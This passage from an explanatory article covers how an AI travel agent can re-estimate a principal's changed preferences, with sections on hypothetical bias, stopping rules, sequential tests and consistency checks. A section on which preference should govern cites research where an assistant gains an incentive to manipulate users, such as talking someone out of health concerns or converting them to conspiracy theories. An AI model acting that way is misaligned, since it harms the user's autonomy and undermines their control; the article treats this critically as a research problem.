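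This matters for cheap talk in particular, because if an hour is worth $100 to the principal but their answers suggest $70, a warning about overspending could lower the figure further. Even for ordinary goods, the effect of cheap talk varies. It seems to work better when people don't know the product well, and in one experiment it worked only for those who found the task easy. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that it helps more when the bias is larger and when researchers combine it with other remedies. Cheap talk therefore seems unlikely to help much when a frequent traveler is choosing between two flights. If the agent is asking whether to book an extra trip, a reminder that the principal can decline may be more useful. When researchers repeated such a reminder in every question of a food survey, it reduced or eliminated the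 bias in what people said they would pay for different attributes.

An agent can truthfully use consequential wording, because the principal's answers will affect which flights they get. The explanation suggested earlier, "Your answer will help me choose future flights", is already worded this way. The results are mixed. One study of renewable energy found no significant effect on what people would pay. Another found that people would pay more if they believed the survey would affect policy, but less if they believed they would have to pay. The agent should therefore mention payment as well as the effect on future flights, for example by saying that it will charge the principal's card for the flights they choose.

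Certainty follow-ups look best in the table, but they require a cutoff for how certain an answer must be. A cutoff chosen to make stated spending match real spending will remove the bias in that dataset but may not work in another. Researchers have not agreed on how to use certainty ratings in choice experiments, and one comparison of three methods concluded that the wrong one can make the bias worse. A common approach changes an unsure "yes" to a "no", which makes little sense when the choice is between two flights and neither is a "no". A travel agent could instead assume a lower scale for answers the principal is unsure about, which gives those answers less weight without changing which flight they favor. Each rating also adds a question for the principal to answer.

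Some health researchers gave people a night to think before answering, which often lowered the amount people said they would pay, by up to about 40%. But in a study of payments to encourage better hygiene, people given extra time gave answers that matched real behavior less accurately. An agent can let the principal reply the next day if that is convenient, but has little reason to insist on it.

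### Combining answers with bookings

The agent often has both hypothetical answers and real bookings from the same person. It shouldn't treat them as a single dataset, because people may choose more consistently in one setting than in the other. Haghani and colleagues report that such differences in scale are one of the few findings that researchers in all four fields largely agree on.

The solution is to estimate one set of partworths from both sources but give each source its own scale:

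real bookings: P(faster flight) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(c₁ + βᵀx))]

stated answers: P(faster flight) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*λ*(c₂ + βᵀx))]

As before, β contains the partworths and x the differences between the two flights. The scale of the real bookings is set to 1, and *λ* is the scale of the stated answers relative to it. The constants c₁ and c₂ capture anything else that favors the faster flight in one setting, such as the agent having selected it in advance. (If the question is whether to buy at all, the constants capture how eager people are to buy, which is where hypothetical answers are often wrong.) The agent multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices and answers to get the joint likelihood:

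posterior ∝ prior × ∏ P(real bookings) × ∏ P(stated answers)

The table shows what the agent might find if it estimated the partworths separately first.

| Source | Price partworth (per $100) | Time partworth (per hour) | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bookings | 1.0 | 1.0 | $100 |
| Stated answers, less consistent | 0.5 | 0.5 | $100 |
| Stated answers, biased against time | 1.0 | 0.7 | $70 |

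In the second row, *λ* = 0.5 makes the two sources agree. If the options are nearly balanced, each stated answer then provides about a quarter as much information as a real booking, so an agent that weighted the two equally would give the stated answers four times too much weight.

No value of *λ* can reconcile the third row with the bookings, because it multiplies both partworths and leaves their ratio at $70. The agent needs an extra term for the bias:

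time partworth in stated answers = *λ*(β_time + *δ*)

Here *δ* is −0.3. Stated answers alone can't separate *δ* from the true partworth, because they measure only their sum. If the agent knows only that hypothetical answers may be $20 too high or too low, its estimate may still be off by $20 after a hundred more hypothetical questions.

To estimate *λ* and *δ*, the agent needs answers and bookings from a period when the principal's preferences were stable. It could compare last spring's answers with last spring's bookings, then apply the same corrections to this autumn's answers. If it compared this autumn's answers with last spring's bookings, it might mistake a real change for hypothetical bias. One principal rarely provides enough data for a precise estimate, so a company could estimate typical corrections from many users and let each agent adjust them. Without these corrections, the agent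 can still detect a change by comparing new hypothetical answers with old ones.

Haghani and colleagues conclude that joint models often predict better than models based on hypothetical answers alone. In a study of doctors prescribing medication for alcoholism, the stated and real partworths were the same apart from scale. John Buckell and Stephane Hess (2019) corrected both the scale and the constants in a model of smokers' choices, which substantially changed its forecasts.

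The agent can also connect the two sources by building questions from real choices, as long as it keeps those choices in its model. For example, it could ask whether the principal would still have chosen a recently booked flight if it had cost $50 more. In a 2019 study of commuters, ordinary hypothetical questions underestimated the value of time, while questions like this gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of real choices. They also better predicted real choices that the researchers had set aside. But in a 2017 laboratory experiment, referring to a real experience lowered the stated value of time, which would worsen the usual bias.

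### Why bookings are not a clean standard

All of this treats real bookings as the truth, but the agent helped produce them. It decides which flights the principal sees and which one is preselected. A busy principal may accept the preselected flight without looking at the alternatives.

Suppose the principal values an hour at $100, and the agent often books trips for which a faster flight saves five hours for $400 extra. When the principal compares the two flights, they choose the faster one 73% of the time. When they don't compare them, they accept whichever flight the agent selected. The table shows the value of an hour that the agent would infer if it treated every accepted booking as a choice.

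| How often the principal compares the flights | Agent selects the slow flight | Agent selects the fast flight |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $100 | $100 |
| Half the time | $69 | $117 |
| 30% of the time | $55 | $129 |
| 10% of the time | $29 | $152 |

An agent that still uses an estimate of $60 an hour for the principal's time will choose the slow flight. If the principal now values an hour at $100 but checks only 30% of the bookings, their behavior will seem to confirm the old estimate. A hypothetical answer with a 30% bias would then be more accurate than the bookings.

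The constant c₁ can absorb part of this effect, but it is better to model the inattention directly:

P(principal swaps the flight) = P(principal compares the flights) × P(principal prefers the other one)

The agent can estimate the first probability from how often the principal opens the list of alternatives. This estimate is rough, because someone can open the list and barely read it. The agent should record which flights it showed, in what order, which one it had preselected and whether the principal looked at the others. Otherwise, it can't tell later whether the principal actually chose the flight they accepted.

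Ordinary market data have similar problems. Haghani and colleagues note that researchers often don't know which options people considered or what the rejected ones were like, and that real markets may offer too little variety. If faster flights on a route always cost about $80 per hour saved, the principal's bookings can show whether they value an hour at more or less than $80, but not much else. The agent can make this worse by filtering. If it hides every flight that costs more than $60 per hour saved, it will never see the principal choose one.

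Real choices also depend on who pays. A principal whose employer covers the fare may book a flight that costs $150 more to save an hour, but refuse to pay $75 to save an hour on holiday. Both choices are real, but the first reflects the employer's travel policy as well as the principal's tastes.

To get cleaner evidence, the agent can show two suitable flights, with neither preselected, for some randomly chosen bookings. Choosing at random keeps these bookings from coming mainly from unusual trips. Each one takes the principal slightly longer than accepting a default, but it involves real money and a real comparison. The agent can set some of these choices aside as holdout questions to test its new model.

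## When to stop asking and how to adopt the new preferences

As the agent becomes more certain of its principal's preferences, it learns less from each further question, but each question takes just as much of the principal's time. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to stop asking and a way to use what it has learned without losing the old model.

### Stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) describes this rule and another, which is to keep asking until the model reaches a target accuracy. A fixed number lets the agent promise in advance how many questions it will ask, but the principal has to answer all of them even if the first three answers were enough.

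An agent can also stop when its estimate reaches a target precision. If it has widened its belief about the value of an hour to a standard deviation of $30, it needs at least six answers to five-hour questions to reach $15, and at least 15 to reach $10. The right target depends on the decision. For a flight that costs $80 per hour saved, a standard deviation of $15 is small enough if the estimate is $150, but even $10 is too large if the estimate is $82.

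With a posterior threshold, the agent stops asking once the probability of one explanation reaches a set level, such as 95%. Other rules are based on the value of more information. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) calculates how much a question would improve the best recommendation on average, and suggests using this figure to decide when to stop. An agent following this rule stops when no likely answer would change its next action.

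Judging questions one at a time can make the agent stop too early, because three answers together may change a booking that no single answer would. A safer rule is to stop only when asking costs more than a perfect answer would be worth. If the agent is 88% sure and a wrong booking costs $40, a perfect answer is worth 12% of $40, or $4.80. No real question can be worth more, so the agent should stop if asking costs $5. If a wrong booking costs $400, it should continue until it is about 99% sure.

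The table applies these rules to the earlier question about paying $400 to save five hours. The agent starts with equal probabilities that an hour is worth $60 or $100.

| Rule | When the agent stops | Average number of questions | Chance of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | After 5 answers | 5 | 12% |
| Fixed number | After 11 answers | 11 | 5% |
| 95% sure | One answer leads by three | 6 | 5% |
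| A perfect answer is worth less than $5 | One answer leads by two | 3 | 12% |
| One more answer can't change the booking | After 1 answer | 1 | 27% |

Some stopping rules are based on information instead of money. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves that a robot that scores questions by information gain minus a penalty for asking should stop exactly when the best remaining question has a negative score. To set the penalty, the designer has to decide how much of the principal's effort a bit of information is worth. *VISTA* (2026), a method for personalizing language models, avoids this decision by stopping when the best question's expected information falls below a set fraction of its starting value. In our example, the five-hour question yields 0.16 bits at the start and 0.03 bits once the agent is 95% sure, so a threshold of one fifth would stop at the same point as the 95% rule. But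 a relative threshold can waste questions when the agent had little to learn about the principal to begin with.

### The sequential test

The 95% rule is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the 1940s. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that the test needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates.

A principal who values an hour at $100 accepts the five-hour offer 73.1% of the time, and one who values it at $60 accepts 26.9% of the time. A "yes" is therefore 2.72 times as likely if an hour is worth $100, and a "no" is 2.72 times as likely if it is worth $60. One "yes" and one "no" cancel out, so only the lead matters:

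odds of $100 against $60 = 2.72^(yes answers − no answers)

A lead of two gives odds of 7.4 to 1, or 88%. A lead of three gives 20 to 1, or just over 95%, so the agent stops there.

The average number of questions is the average final lead divided by the average progress per answer. The final lead is three in the right direction 95.3% of the time and three in the wrong direction 4.7% of the time, so it averages 2.72 in the right direction. Each answer moves the lead in that direction by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 on average, so the test takes an average of 2.72 / 0.462, or about six questions.

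When offered the chance to pay $80 to save one hour, the two principals accept 55% and 45% of the time. Each answer multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so the agent needs a lead of 15. The lead grows by an average of 0.1 per answer and averages 13.6 at the end, which gives the 136 questions mentioned earlier.

The number of questions varies widely around the average of six. With the five-hour question, the agent finishes after three answers 41% of the time and within five answers 65% of the time, but 12% of the time it needs more than nine. If the principal will answer only five questions, the agent can stop as soon as three answers agree. It will then ask 3.8 questions on average and be right 88% of the time.

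If the agent is already 73% sure of a change after an alarm, it is in the same position as if it had started from even odds and received one "yes". It then needs two more "yes" answers than "no" answers to become 95% sure that an hour is worth $100, or four more "no" answers than "yes" answers to become 95% sure that nothing has changed.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows the scale, that the answers are independent, and that an hour is worth either $60 or $100. The next table shows what happens if the agent still stops at a lead of three when one of these assumptions is false.

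| What is actually true | What the agent concludes | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | Wrong 5% of the time | 6 |
| The scale is half what the agent assumes | Wrong 18% of the time | 8 |
| The principal just repeats the first answer | Wrong 27% of the time | 3 |
| An hour is worth $80 | $60 or $100, equally often | 9 |
| An hour is worth $150 | $100, almost always | 3 |

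In every row, the agent believes it is 95% sure. If it knew the scale had halved, it would wait for a lead of six, which takes about 22 questions. Using different flights each time makes it harder for the principal to repeat an answer from memory. The last two rows are a reason to keep a full range of possible values, as in the earlier sections, and to ask about more than one price per hour.

With a full range, though, the agent can ask many questions about a near tie. If an hour is worth $81 and the flight costs $80 per hour saved, finding the better flight takes many answers and gains almost nothing. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) therefore stops when the leading option is probably good enough. Its program asks how strongly a person prefers one option to another, ranks the options again after each answer, and compares the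 leader with its closest untested rival. It stops when there is at most a 10% probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best option.

In simulations, this rule saved 11–36% of the comparisons allowed after the initial ones. When the rule stopped the questions, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of cases, close to the intended limit. As with the sequential test, this result depends on a reasonable assumption about how noisy the answers are. A travel agent could accept a loss of up to $10 when choosing whether to pay $160 more for a flight that saves two hours. Either booking would then be acceptable if an hour is worth between $75 and $85 to the principal.

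### Checking the result

The principal has limited patience for questions, so adding checks leaves room for fewer other questions. If two of five questions give the agent no information about the trade-off, its chance of reaching the right conclusion in the example falls from 88% to 82%. The table shows how three common checks would perform if the agent used each one once.

| Check | Cost out of five questions | Fails although nothing is wrong | Passes although something is wrong |
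|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout: predict the answer to a five-hour question | None if the agent uses the answer afterwards, otherwise one | 27% | 27% if the old preferences still hold |
| Repeat an earlier five-hour question | None if the answers are independent, otherwise one | 39% | 50% if the principal answers at random |
| Offer a flight that is both slower and more expensive | One | Under 1% | 50% if the principal answers at random |

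Holdout questions work better in surveys, where researchers can average over many people. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, the model predicted the share of students who would make a fixed choice to within six percentage points. A single answer from one principal can't provide such a test. A holdout can still be useful if the agent asks about a different price per hour, since the answer may reveal a value it hadn't considered. The agent should write down its prediction before asking, then include the answer in its estimate.

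Repeated questions mainly measure noise. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies and asked each person the first choice question again at the end, with the two options swapped. On average, people gave the same answer 77% of the time. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeat. If each answer has the same independent chance *τ* of being the wrong way round, then

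agreement = 1 − 2*τ*(1 − *τ*)

Agreement of 75% between first and repeated answers implies that about 15% of answers are wrong. A company could estimate this error rate from many users, but one repeated question is weak evidence about one principal. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* points out that an inconsistent repeat doesn't violate random utility theory. The agent should treat it as another noisy answer, not as proof of carelessness.

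An agent may be able to spot signs of carelessness without asking extra questions. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, gathered evidence from 59 surveys and estimated that about 25% of people contradict themselves. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the study, people who were very preoccupied before the survey were 13 percentage points more likely to do so. In one experiment, inconsistency was near 50% when people had two seconds to answer and 26% when they had six. An agent can record how long each answer takes and avoid asking when the user is busy.

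An agent can detect some careless answers by including a dominated option, such as a flight that is both slower and more expensive, but it learns nothing about the trade-off from that question. A principal who likes the airline may also have a good reason to choose the dominated flight. In the Ugandan study, 3–8% of students in each group chose a dominated option, and the researchers kept their answers because such choices can be reasonable. With only five questions, the agent should save this check for when earlier answers look strange.

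The last check is a summary that the principal can correct, such as "I now estimate that saving an hour is worth about $100 to you on flights like these. Last spring my estimate was $60. What should I change?" The summary doesn't use up a choice question, but it takes time to read. It can also reveal a reason the agent missed, such as a recent missed connection. The agent should show it after the choice questions, because seeing the estimate first could influence the answers. *Guidance or Misdirection?* describes a similar problem with practice questions, which can anchor people on the first values they see. If the principal accepts the summary, the agent can treat this as permission to use the new estimate, but shouldn't count it as another independent answer.

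### Which preference should govern

Even if the agent has measured the change correctly, it isn't obvious that it should follow the new preference. Keswani and colleagues raise this problem in their study of kidney allocation, where some participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. Their choices alone couldn't show whether they were tired, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide, or had worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are.

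The usual answer is to follow the latest preference. If a principal asks for apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday, the agent should buy oranges. This rule is hard to justify by saying that people know more on Tuesday. People also forget things, and the same argument would let an agent ignore today's instruction because next week's might be better informed.

A stronger reason comes from research on corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction. An agent that gave every instruction equal weight would be very hard to correct. After 364 daily requests for apples, the principal would have to ask for oranges for about a year before the agent switched. An agent that gives all old answers full weight has the same problem. For the principal to stay in control, later instructions must eventually override earlier ones, even if the later preference is no wiser. The agent can still delay briefly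 to confirm a surprising request.

But the agent may have caused the change in preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If the assistant aims only to satisfy Alice's later self, it has a reason to talk her out of her health concerns.

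In another of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, scored by his current preferences, and gains 100 for each later one, scored by his new preferences. A system that adds up these scores will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that always follows Bob's initial preferences won't convert him, but if he starts as a believer, it will act to keep him one.

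Asking Bob again may not help, because once he believes conspiracy theories, he will sincerely ask for more of them. Re-elicitation can therefore measure a preference accurately and still legitimize a change that the agent should never have caused.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. This protects both versions of Bob, but often the only permitted choice is to do nothing. Their examples are small and artificial, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it does so in practice.

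*Constructive Alignment* argues that such caution makes the objective of little use, because systems inevitably influence people. It proposes reflective endorsement, a test of whether people would still support what happened when they look back with their final preferences. This test allows for changes that people come to value. But a converted Bob might endorse his conversion, so the limits on influence described earlier are also needed.

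Other researchers warn against simply keeping the old preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that holding people to their current values may prevent experiences that would change those values, and that agents may gain hidden incentives to make their users more predictable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that a system could follow the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but concedes that this is only a partial solution because informed preferences can change too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible change from manipulation and stresses the role of people's preferences about how their own preferences change.

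Nobody has settled when an agent should follow a principal's new preferences over their old ones, but a travel agent can follow the latest preference by default. An exception is when the principal has set a rule for moments of temptation, such as a spending limit "even if I ask for more". The agent should then remind them of the rule and perhaps wait a day before following a new instruction.

The other exception is a change that the agent may have caused. If the agent booked a tight connection and the principal missed it, the new preference reflects real experience and should count. If the change appeared only after the agent began labeling expensive flights "recommended", the agent should say so, remove the label and ask again later. Until then, it should avoid nonrefundable bookings that depend on the new estimate. In both cases, a clear instruction about a particular flight still takes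 priority over the model.

### A complete run

In the travel example, an hour was worth $60 to the principal and may now be worth $100, either because time matters more or because money matters less. The agent initially considers these two explanations equally likely.

To tell the three possibilities apart, the agent includes one question about a lie-flat seat, which is worth $500 if money matters less and $300 otherwise. For simplicity, we consider only these possibilities and assume that answers are as consistent as real choices.

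| Step | Result | No change: $60 | Time matters more: $100 | Money matters less: $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Five repeated choices | Three reversals | 27% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Replay of 40 old choices | 36 reproduced, as before | 27% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Save five hours for $400? | Yes | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| Lie-flat seat for $400? | No | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| Save five hours for $400, on another route? | Yes | 7% | 68% | 26% |
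| Save five hours for $400, on a third route? | Yes | 3% | 73% | 24% |
| Holdout: save five hours for $600? | No | 4% | 74% | 22% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The replay reveals no fault in the agent, so the agent considers asking. The principal will probably buy about ten similar tickets over the coming year. By the earlier calculation, better information is therefore worth up to $48. A five-question session costs about $9, so the agent runs one.

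The answer about the seat slightly raises the probability that nothing has changed, because it is evidence against money mattering less. After the fourth answer, the agent is 97% sure that an hour is now worth $100, which passes its 95% threshold. It uses the last question as a holdout and predicts a "no" with 72% probability. The answer is "no", which would have had only an 18% probability if an hour were worth $150, so it also makes a much larger change less likely.

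The agent then shows the principal its summary. The principal explains that they have a new baby and want to get home sooner, but that this doesn't apply to family holidays. The agent adopts the new value provisionally, only for trips the principal takes alone, and leaves its other estimates unchanged. There is still a 22% chance that money matters less to the principal, which would make a lie-flat seat worth $500, but the agent's average estimate is $344, so it still won't pay $400 for one.

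The agent saves the old partworths with the date, the questions and the answers, so it can restore them if the principal asks. It also watches the principal's next real choices, and for the next few solo trips it shows two flights with neither preselected.

| Next real choice | Principal takes | Probability that an hour is still worth $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Save two hours for $160 | Faster flight | 2% |
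| Save three hours for $240 | Slower flight | 4% |
| Save three hours for $240 | Faster flight | 2% |

A single choice of the slower flight barely changes the agent's belief, because someone who now cares more about time would still have a 35% chance of choosing it. If the principal took the slower flight in four of five such choices, the agent should reconsider whether the principal now cares more about time. This would have at least a 42% chance of happening if the old preferences still held, but only a 6% chance if the principal did care more about time. Even then, the agent should ask before restoring the old model, because the principal's preferences may have changed again.
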